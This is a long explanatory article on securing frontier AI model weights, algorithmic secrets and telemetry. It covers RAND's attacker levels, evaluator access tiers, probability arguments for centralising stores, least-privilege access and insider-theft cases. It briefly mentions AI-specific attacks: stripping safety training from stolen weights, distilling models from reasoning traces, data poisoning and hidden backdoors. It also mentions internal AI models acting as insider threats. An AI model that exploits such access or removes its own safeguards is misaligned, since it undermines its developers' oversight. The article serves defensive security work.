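# Securing centralised access to frontier model weights and internal telemetry

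## What is being protected and who can reach it

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers keep their best models closed. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, while the model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents. These developers also hold nearly all the records that show how the models behave. Access is therefore centralised, meaning that anyone who wants to reach a model itself or those records has to go through a small number of systems, people and organisations.

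To secure centralised access to frontier model weights and internal telemetry, the developer has to stop people from stealing or misusing them, and somebody has to decide which outsiders may look at them and how closely. Neither task can start without an inventory of what the developer holds, where it is kept and who can reach it.

### What there is to steal

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training starts with random values and adjusts them step by step, over a huge body of text, until the model predicts that text well. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the model's code and suitable hardware can run the model.

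RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused its report on securing model weights because they are the product of everything costly in AI development. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). The thief might be able to infer the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, from the structure of the weights. These are 2024 prices, but the enormous gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it makes the weights worth stealing.

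The theft is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall a stolen file the way it can close a customer's account. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training the developer added before release. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

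The weights of Mistral Large 4, a newer model from the same French company, would fit on a portable drive. Its documentation lists 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). At two bytes each, a common precision, they take up about 2.1 terabytes, which a connection running at one gigabit per second could transfer in a little under five hours. The model uses only about 50 billion of the weights for a given token, because it sends each token through a handful of its 128 specialised subnetworks, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. A thief still needs the whole file, since the next token may go through different subnetworks.

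The file's size depends on the precision of the weights, though. In *Mistral Large 4*, Lautier puts the file at about 610 gigabytes when each weight takes four bits, and mentions third-party versions as small as 233 gigabytes, whose loss of quality has not been publicly measured. RAND assumed that the large size of frontier weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That assumption is less safe if a thief can compress the weights before moving them, because the transfer is then much smaller.

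A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure loses them hours of work rather than weeks, and a single project can produce many. The version of Large 4 that Mistral opened for preview on 6 October 2026 and the one whose weights it published on 29 October are checkpoints of the same model, separated by three weeks of further training, according to Mistral. To a thief, a late checkpoint is worth about as much as the finished weights, and one from before the safety training may be worth more because it has few safeguards to remove. Outside evaluators who test a model before its release typically work on a checkpoint, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence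 think tank, published with support from Google.

Developers also have know-how to protect, including the model's architecture and the training methods that people in the field call algorithmic secrets. These are harder to guard than the weights. RAND observed that the architecture is a small piece of information that many researchers and engineers need to know, and any of them could memorise it. According to Thiergart, some algorithmic secrets are only a couple of lines of code. A thief who has only these cannot run the victim's model, but can speed up their own research or plan better-informed sabotage of the victim's. RAND's report does not cover such secrets, so a developer could follow all its advice on weights and still lose them.

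Activations are the numbers each layer of a model computes while turning an input into an output. Most are discarded almost immediately unless someone saves them. A thief could not run the model using its activations alone, but they contain information about the text that produced them, so a leak could expose what users typed. A large enough collection might also help a rival train an imitation.

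Reasoning traces are the working that many current models write out before they answer. Because they are in ordinary language, they are the easiest of a model's inner workings for a person to read and for a competitor to use. A competitor that trains a weaker model on many traces can give it some of the stronger model's skill without obtaining the stronger model's weights.

Internal telemetry is the broadest and most varied category. It covers the records that a developer's systems keep of training, model use and staff activity, including prompts, reasoning traces, the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and alerts from monitoring programs. Stolen prompts can expose customers' secrets, and a rival can learn from training logs which ideas worked and which wasted time. An attacker can learn from alerts what triggers detection, and can use staff records to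 choose whose account to hijack. An intruder may also want to alter or delete telemetry, since the log of a break-in is often the only evidence of it.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can find out what the model can do, but they need the telemetry to find out what it did on a particular day and who it affected.

### Where it sits and who can reach it

The inventory below is roughly typical for a closed model the size of Large 4, from training to use. The details vary by developer, and one that owns its data centres has no separate cloud operator to worry about.

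| Stop | What sits there | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The weights as they change, new checkpoints, activations, training logs | Training engineers, cluster administrators and the automated jobs they start |
| Storage | Saved checkpoints, backups, archived logs | Storage administrators, plus every person or program with permission to read the files |
| Serving machines | Working copies of the released weights, live prompts, reasoning traces | Engineers who run the service and the software that installs new versions; customers reach only the outputs |
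| Research tools | Checkpoints, saved activations, experimental variants, samples of user traffic | Researchers and the AI agents that work for them |
| Cloud operator | The machines, disks and network underneath the other stops | The operator's administrators and technicians, within the limits that contracts and encryption set |
| Evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to open, from plain outputs to internals | The evaluator's staff, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
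| Outside supplier | Data that passes through bought-in tools, such as logging or coding software | The supplier's staff and subcontractors, as far as the tool gives them a way in |

Real inventories are messier than this, partly because there are many copies of the weights. A developer that serves millions of customers runs the same weights on many machines at once, and RAND noted that the commercial need to stay online limits how far anyone can isolate them. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into the data centres. Her account is based on working with the laboratories, not on an audit, and is more than a year old, but it is still a good reason to search for copies before drawing up the list.

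Telemetry spreads further than weights do. Suppose a customer sends a prompt. The serving machine computes activations and discards them, writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and stores the exchange in a log. A monitoring program scans the log and raises an alert, so a safety analyst reads the exchange. Months later, a researcher copies it into a dataset for an experiment. If the logging tool came from an outside supplier, the supplier's servers may hold another copy. The prompt is now in several places, each with a different set of readers, although nobody has broken a rule.

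The right-hand column of the table has to include both people and programs because both can hold authorised access. In security work, an insider is anyone with authorised access who may misuse it or have it hijacked, including staff, contractors and evaluators. Thiergart argued that developers should treat the AI models inside their data centres as a new type of insider threat, since a model that runs experiments or manages machines holds permissions much as an employee does.

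Each line of the inventory should also record what each person or program can do there. Running a model, reading its weights, changing them and copying them out are separate abilities, but ordinary computer permissions tend to bundle them. RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. For example, an engineer testing a new feature needs the model to answer questions but does not need to open the weights file. A large share of the people in the table could therefore lose the ability to copy the weights with little effect on their work.

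### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for outsiders' access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, a person sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full use of the weights and internal computations, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds a fourth term, outside-the-box access, for material about the model: documentation, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

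Authors draw the boundaries differently. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, includes source code in white-box access but typically not training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists one form of fine-tuning under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues would put it close to white-box access. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that an evaluator had "grey-box access" without a list of what the evaluator could do.

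Testers outside the company have reason to want more than black-box access, which shows them only a model's outputs. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so these testers have to guess which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such testing misses backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and other rare failures. Black-box access also hides which part of the system produced a response. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about making a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or a separate filter may have stepped in. In the last two cases, a thief with the weights could extract the knowledge. *Expanding External Access* also notes that guardrails can obscure what a model can do, and adds that reasoning traces can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a true limit.

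*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that regulators should require black-box testing as a minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This leaves open whether black-box testing is enough for an evaluator looking for hidden dangers. The paper also warns that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

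In principle, honest evaluators can get the access they need without being able to copy the model's parameters, which are what a thief most wants. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which an evaluator analyses the model through an interface. In their table of access levels, this arrangement permits every technique that white-box access does except copying the parameters. Whether such an interface would withstand a determined attacker is an engineering problem.

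### Keeping thieves out and letting people in

Security controls keep unauthorised people out and limit authorised people to what they are permitted to do. Who should be authorised is a separate question, which depends on who has a legitimate interest in how the model behaves and whether the developer alone should judge that. Good security does not settle this question, since a developer with excellent encryption may still be wrong to refuse an evaluator access. A developer with an admirably open access policy may also be implementing it on machines that are easy to break into.

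People confuse the two questions because both are described as being about "access", and because the answer to each affects the other. Every evaluator given access is another insider whose account could be hijacked, so a developer that cites security when it turns one away may have a valid concern. Judging that concern requires knowing which asset the evaluator would reach, by what route, and whether a narrower route would be enough. Hurel and colleagues describe how, when these questions go unanswered, developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators lack the information to do their work. Security may also not be the only reason for a refusal. A company that wants to keep its code private for commercial reasons has an incentive to believe that there are better ways to verify its systems. Casper and colleagues recall that Google, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in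 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

Access to Mistral Large 4 changed within a month. From 6 October customers could query a preview, and Exame reported that selected security specialists, partners and public authorities would get a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cybersecurity abilities. On 29 October Mistral published the weights for anyone to download. According to RAND, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so theft of those weights is no longer a concern. The specialised variant that, according to news.at, Mistral offers only to chosen partners such as Orange Cyberdefense can still be stolen, as can any records Mistral keeps of its customers' prompts.

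## Judging the threat and what centralising access changes

An inventory lists what a developer has to protect. How strongly to protect it depends on who might attack it and what they can do. Controls that stop a hobbyist will not stop an intelligence agency, but if only hobbyists ever attack, a developer that built defences against an agency has wasted money and slowed down its own researchers.

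RAND's 2024 report on model weights gives developers a way to reason about the threat. It lists attack methods, ranks attackers by their resources, and defines a security level for each rank of attacker. It also advises developers to keep copies of the weights in as few places as possible. That is good advice for weights, but it applies less well to logs, evaluators' files or what researchers know.

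### The ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and searched the public record for past attacks. It then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a single technique that brings a thief closer to the weights, such as guessing a password or bribing an engineer. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret. Outsiders cannot check the secret cases, but RAND relied on them for only a few advanced techniques.

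| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the encryption or login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another, less secure copy of the data |
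| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Working out a secret key from a machine's electrical emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB drive in the car park |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a company whose software the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Training an agent to win a job at the developer |

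Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it plugs into. Others need an army, and as an example of "military takeover" the report cites the soldiers who broke into data centres during Myanmar's 2021 coup. Money spent defending against one kind of attack in the table does not make up for neglecting another, because an attacker who cannot get past the software security may still gain access through a cleaner.

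### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The table condenses both sets of definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
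| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most professional attacks that are untargeted or take moderate effort |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 can likely stop both |
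| OC4, leading state groups on ordinary business | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5, the top states' highest priorities | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, and an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 describes the handful that a state cares about most. SL5 is worded more cautiously than the other levels, and in 2024 RAND considered it unachievable.

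Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND placed each new measure at the level matching the weakest class of attacker that could realistically use the technique it defends against. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were likely out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for states, so a developer that worries only about criminals and its own staff can reasonably leave them for later.

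SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A disgruntled researcher falls under OC3, along with professional criminal gangs, because robust protection against either requires a similar investment.

### One vector, scored twice

One AI-specific attack vector is to exploit an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware that developers use to train and run models. RAND gives several examples. ShellTorch let attackers run their own code through TorchServe, a program that serves models to users. LeftoverLocals let one program read data, possibly including weights, that another program had left in the memory of the same machine's graphics chip.

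In its press release, RAND (2024) put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw of this kind at less than 20%, and the most capable state's at more than 80%. The definitions of the two classes explain the gap. An amateur has a few days, $1,000 and no foothold inside the company, which is enough to run a free scanning tool and look for software that hasn't been updated. A state can have a team search the same software for months for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. It may also have some zero-days already. According to earlier RAND research, the median time between one party finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it too was five years.

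These percentages are rough estimates of the chance that a single operation, by the most capable member of its class, can complete this step against an average technology company with only SL1 security. They are not the chance of stealing the weights, because a step counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to them, even if much remains to be done. If a theft took three steps, each as hard as this one and independent of the others, the amateur's chance of completing all three would be below 1% and the state's above 51%. However, a large number of attackers can partly make up for their low individual chances. If ten amateurs each had a 10% chance and tried different things, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them completed the step.

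The scores are expert opinion, not measurements. RAND describes them as a rough centre of the views it heard rather than a strict average, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Fourteen of the 32 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who know the systems well but have a stake in how demanding the advice is. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers but disagreed about spying, physical break-ins and the most capable states, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers who matter most.

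RAND thought the assessments could well be too low, because the public learns of only some attacks, and officials told the researchers that the vast majority of the top states' operations they knew about had never become public. It also warned that some scores could change greatly over time, and expected AI tools to improve many kinds of attack, starting with tailored phishing emails. The scores are useful for deciding which weaknesses to fix first, but are too rough to convert into a yearly probability of theft.

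### Fewer stores for the weights

RAND's list of measures that it urged developers to adopt straight away begins with centralising all copies of the weights in a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. RAND said in 2024 that none of the listed measures was in wide use and that all were feasible within a year. The full report calls centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls. A security team cannot encrypt, monitor or restrict a copy that it does not know about.

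Forgotten copies have led to data breaches in other fields. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less secure system outside its live service. In an AI company, the equivalent might be an old training checkpoint, or a copy that a researcher made for a brief experiment and never deleted.

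Keeping more copies of the weights can raise the chance of theft considerably. Suppose a developer keeps a full copy in each of five stores, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and assume for now that the breaches are independent. These inputs are invented for illustration, since RAND's scores are per operation and give no yearly rate. The probability that no store is breached is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of theft is about 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single store.

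If *n* independent stores each have a chance *p* of being breached in a given year, the chance of theft that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula treats one stolen copy as a total loss, which is right for weights because a thief needs only one copy, and keeping the other copies secure doesn't reduce the developer's loss.

For weights, a single store would need a breach chance above 9.6%, nearly five times the original figure, before it was worse than the five. People sometimes object that centralisation concentrates the risk in one store and makes that store a more attractive target, but a developer that spends on one store what it used to spend on five is more likely to lower the chance of a breach than to raise it.

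The security of each store matters as well as the number of stores. If the developer has one store with a 2% chance of theft and a neglected backup with a 10% chance, the combined chance is 11.8%, which is higher than for five well-guarded stores. Finding and deleting one neglected copy may therefore be a better use of a month than strengthening the main store.

A store here means a separately defended place, however many files it holds. It makes sense to count the machines that serve customers as one large store if they share the same network, administrators and keys, because an attacker who gets past those defences may reach all of them. The formula also leaves out the risk of losing the weights altogether to fire or sabotage. A developer needs a backup, and the backup counts as another store unless a thief would be unable to read it.

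### Logs follow a different rule

Centralising affects the risk to internal telemetry differently, because logs are not copies of one another and a breach exposes only those in the breached store. An intruder who breaches one of five stores gets a fifth of the logs if the developer has divided them equally, but all of them if the developer keeps them in a single store.

| Illustrative case, 2% yearly breach chance per store | Five independent stores | One store |
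|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the weights (full copy in every store) | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance of losing some logs (a fifth in each store) | 9.6% | 2% |
| Share of the logs lost in one breach | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of losing all the logs in the same year | About 3 in a billion | 2% |
| Average share of the logs lost per year | 2% | 2% |

The average loss is the same whether or not the records are pooled. Pooling replaces frequent small leaks with a rare complete one, which is worse if a complete leak does more than five times the harm of a partial one. It often would, because records are more valuable when they can be combined. A prompt with no name attached may embarrass nobody, but it could if the attacker also has the table that links account numbers to customers. Similarly, a list of monitoring alerts is more useful to an attacker who also has the staff directory.

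The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' files, shows how bad the rare case can be. Attackers whom RAND describes as based in China got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of security clearance applications. RAND calls it the largest breach of US federal data in history. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. An access token (a digital pass) gave more access than its makers intended, so the data could be reached without a break-in.

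Some logs are still worth pooling, because an intruder who moves from a researcher's laptop to a training cluster leaves a little evidence in each place, and an analyst who sees only one of the logs may miss the pattern. But detection mostly requires records of who connected to what and when, and seldom the full text of customers' prompts. A developer can therefore pool the connection records and either leave the prompts where they are or delete them sooner.

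### Stores that fail together

All of these figures assume that a breach of one store does not make a breach of the others more likely, which is rarely true in a company. The stores often share administrators, software and a login system. One flaw or stolen password can then open all five in an evening, and a supplier whose tool is installed on every store can cause the same kind of failure.

If about half of each store's 2% risk comes from weaknesses peculiar to that store, and half from an administrator account that opens all five, then each of the five local breaches has a 1% chance, and so does the loss of the shared account. The chance of at least one of these six separate events is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%.

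For the weights, the chance of theft is lower than 9.6% here only because the example keeps each store's total risk at 2%. If the shared account's risk is added to the original 2%, the chance of theft rises to 10.5%. A single store is safer in both cases.

The shared account raises the chance of losing all the logs from about 3 in a billion to about 1%, since one stolen password is now enough. A developer that splits its logs among five stores but gives one team the keys to all of them has the inconvenience of separation and very little of the protection. RAND makes the related point that an attacker with 50 zero-days can get through layers of safeguards that would stop an attacker with two. A developer can check whether its stores are really separate by listing the people, passwords, software and suppliers they have in common. If the list is long, it should treat them as one store.

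### An evaluator with several clients

An outside evaluator that works for several developers is also a pooled store. Four developers might each give the same evaluator a confidential file containing unreleased test results and a list of prompts that get past the model's safeguards. At the same illustrative 2% annual chance of a breach, there is a 2% chance each year that all four files leak together. If each developer had used a different evaluator, the chance of all four files leaking in the same year would be about one in six million, assuming the evaluators had nothing important in common. Each developer's own risk is 2% in both cases, so a developer that considers only its own risk can easily overlook the problem.

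If an evaluator takes away a full copy of the weights, they are now held in two stores, and the chance of theft rises from 2% to almost 4%, or to 11.8% if the evaluator's security is as poor as that of the neglected backup. Evaluators who work on the developer's own machines add logins rather than another store, and RAND notes that some of these logins may carry privileged access to internal networks.

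Using a separate evaluator for every developer would make it harder to compare models and apply the same test to each, and few people are skilled enough to do the work. It is more practical for an evaluator to keep each developer's material in a separate system, with separate staff where there are enough people, and to delete it when the work is done. The arithmetic gives developers a good reason to limit what an evaluator takes away and keeps, but a much weaker reason to limit what it sees.

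### Know-how has no vault

RAND's 2024 report left out algorithmic secrets, which RAND then covered in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* in July 2026. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that these secrets, which they call algorithmic insights, "resist centralization". An insight may exist as code on several laptops, as a design document, as a slide shown to executives and as knowledge shared by a dozen researchers. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

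The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Most come from the list for weights, and six are specific to insights:

- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside them
- looking over somebody's shoulder
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

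A glance at a screen may be enough to steal an idea, though it is of little use for stealing two terabytes of weights. The experts gave human intelligence the highest priority of any category. They also rated some techniques as feasible even for amateurs, including tricking employees and using passwords left exposed, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

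A competent thief can apply a stolen insight to every model they later build, though the insight alone doesn't give them a model to run. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use the insight, and its value may last only weeks if other laboratories are about to discover it.

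The formula for weights also applies to a single insight, with people in place of stores. Suppose each person who knows a training trick has a 0.5% chance of letting it slip in a year, again an invented figure. If 100 people know it, the chance that it gets out that year is about 39%. If 20 know it, the chance is under 10%. Putting all the documents into one secure archive doesn't change how many people already know the trick.

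Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each person has only the parts they need, their central principle. It reduces both the number of people who could leak a given insight and the number of insights any one person could leak. Their scale of five insight security levels uses the same attacker classes as the scale for weights. It runs from informal need-to-know habits at level 2, through formal compartments at level 3, to a rule at level 5 that nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

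Dividing work into compartments can slow research, because researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different projects. The upper security levels also bring travel restrictions and limits on remote work. The workshop and follow-up interviews drew on only 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the benefits justified the disruption. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought advanced physical measures such as soundproofing were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Compartments can also fail in a new way, because an internal AI assistant that can search the whole codebase may accidentally show one team's secrets to another.

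### Does secrecy put power in too few hands?

Preventing leaks, which has been the aim so far, can also concentrate power. If a handful of firms keep the best models secret, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Outside researchers can study the models only with the firms' permission. Other companies and whole countries come to depend on suppliers that can change the terms or withdraw the service. Publishing the weights removes much of that power, because anyone with enough hardware can then run, inspect and adapt the model, and nobody can take it away.

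That last advantage is also the main argument against publication, because a published model, like a stolen one, can't be recalled, and its safeguards are just as easy to remove. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later if it proves harmless. It makes sense to wait when the possible harm is very large, such as help with a biological weapon.

The strength of the reply depends on how dangerous the particular model is, and it has little force for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Waiting also does harm that may be hard to reverse, since a firm that spends several years as the only supplier of an important technology can become very difficult to dislodge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading and controlling general improvements in AI "highly contested", and say the answer may change as new capabilities appear. RAND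 likewise says that the decision to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access.

The advice to centralise copies concerns how many stores of weights one company keeps, and does not address how many companies should have frontier models. A developer that plans to publish its weights in three weeks still has reason to guard them until then, if only to finish testing. Theft also does not spread power the way publication does, because a stolen model goes to the criminal group or government that took it and not to universities.

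If five rival developers have comparable models, each kept in a single store with a 2% chance of theft within the year, the chance that somebody steals a model of that quality is the same 9.6%. On security grounds alone, one developer would be safer than five. A leading firm would find this a convenient argument for keeping competitors out, and the calculation ignores the risks of having a single company in charge. A developer also has a commercial motive when it declares its own model too dangerous to publish, as it can when it refuses access to evaluators, so outsiders need enough access to check the claim.

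## Deciding which staff may reach the weights and logs

A developer with a single, well-defended store of weights still has to give some of its staff access. Engineers install new versions of the model, researchers study its internals, and somebody has to repair the storage when it fails. Any of them could copy what they can reach, or have their password stolen by someone who does. A developer can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access, for shorter periods, and by making sure that no one person can take the weights.

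### Replacing standing access with permits

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access required for its task, and only for as long as necessary. To apply this principle, a developer takes its inventory of who can reach the weights and logs, groups those people by role, and writes down the minimum access each role needs.

A RAND list of controls for weights includes this kind of role-based limit. An illustrative version for a frontier developer might look like this:

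| Role | What the work needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who runs the service | Starting, stopping and replacing the copies that serve customers | Opening or copying the weights file |
| Researcher who studies the model's internals | Running experiments on a checkpoint and reading activations | Copying the checkpoint to another system |
| Storage administrator | Moving and repairing files | Reading what is in them |
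| Analyst who handles misuse alerts | The conversation that set off the alert | Searching every customer's prompts |
| Security investigator | Connection records, plus the prompts in an open case | Changing or deleting records |
| Executive | Reports on the model and its use | Direct access to the weights or raw logs |

Once it has the list, the developer removes standing access, which is permission that stays active even when its holder isn't using it. Staff instead request access when a task requires it. Suppose an engineer has to move a checkpoint to a new storage system. She files a request that specifies the checkpoint, the two systems and a four-hour window. A colleague who understands the work and does not report to her checks the request and approves it. The access system then issues a temporary credential that permits only that transfer and expires after four hours. If the transfer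 takes longer, she files another request.

With time-limited access, an engineer who needs the weights or logs for two hours a week can reach them only about 1.2% of the time, so a password stolen at a random moment probably won't give the thief access to them. The time limit does much less to stop the engineer herself, who can wait for a genuine task and make an extra copy during it. Requiring a second person's approval is meant to prevent that.

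Requiring a second person's approval adds little protection if that person cannot see exactly what they are approving, if the requester can change the command afterwards, or if one tired colleague handles 40 requests a day. A developer can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for the most dangerous actions, such as reading all the weights, copying them anywhere, exporting logs in bulk or changing who has access. It can also enforce the approval requirement technically by splitting the encryption key between holders.

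Logs need a lighter version of the two-person rule, because an analyst who has to find a colleague before opening each conversation will not get through many alerts. Analysts can open the conversation that triggered an alert without a colleague, but they need approval to search across many customers. One person with unrestricted access to user records can do serious harm. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced to 42 months in prison, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information associated with critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

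Before granting access to the weights, a developer should ask about outside jobs, financial ties and anyone who might be putting pressure on the applicant. It should ask again every year or so, because people's circumstances change after they are hired. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that the traditional approach is to check someone's identity and then trust what they do, which can miss threats that develop later.

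*What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, a commentary in *SC Media*, argues that theft by a trusted employee is nearly indistinguishable from normal work, because the employee has authorised access and knows the approved ways of moving data. If staff request access for specific tasks, a monitoring program can flag activity that doesn't match the request, such as an engineer's account reading three checkpoints when her request covered one.

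When someone resigns or changes teams, the developer has to close their accounts, cancel their keys and digital passes, and recover their equipment. It should also review what they did in the preceding weeks, since anyone planning to take files may well do so before saying they are leaving.

### What fewer holders and a second person achieve

The risk from access holders follows the same formula as the risk from stores of weights. Suppose each access holder has a 0.1% chance per year of being corrupted or hijacked, independently of the others. With 1,000 holders, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 4.9% for 50 holders.

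If a theft needs two colluders, the developer can also subtract the chance that exactly one of the 50 has gone bad:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹) ≈ 0.12%

| Access holders | Chance of at least one bad holder | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

The two-person rule is far more effective once a developer has reduced the number of people with access. If 1,000 people have access, the rule is not enough protection, because there is a 26% chance that the group includes two people who would misuse their access in the same year.

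The 0.1% figure is invented, and the results are sensitive to it. At 1%, the chance of at least one bad holder among 50 is 39%, and the chance of at least two is 8.9%. This tenfold increase in individual risk makes the chance of at least two about 75 times higher, because that chance grows roughly with the square of the individual risk.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because two dishonest employees may never discover each other or may be unable to approve each other's requests. But it is probably too optimistic overall, because it assumes that holders turn dishonest or are compromised independently of one another. A spy who has recruited one engineer can ask for introductions to her friends, and a phishing campaign can target all 50 holders at once. If a lone bad holder has even a 10% chance of bringing in a colleague, the chance of a colluding pair rises from 0.12% to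 about 0.6%.

An administrator who can reset two employees' passwords can also get around the two-person rule by logging in as both, making the request from one account and approving it from the other. Five administrators with this power, each with the same 0.1% risk, would also raise the total risk to about 0.6%. The developer should therefore count anyone who can change the access system as an access holder, and require a second person to approve their actions too.

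### The Ding, Li and Alfozan cases

Three recent cases involve engineers at leading AI companies. None of the reported accusations is of stealing model weights.

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model, and a custom networking card. Prosecutors said he uploaded the material to a personal Google Cloud account and downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning. They also alleged that an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was promoting his own start-up in China.

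In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (order quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison on the trade-secret counts, which still stand (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Some later news stories still say that he stole the files for China, although no standing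 conviction supports that.

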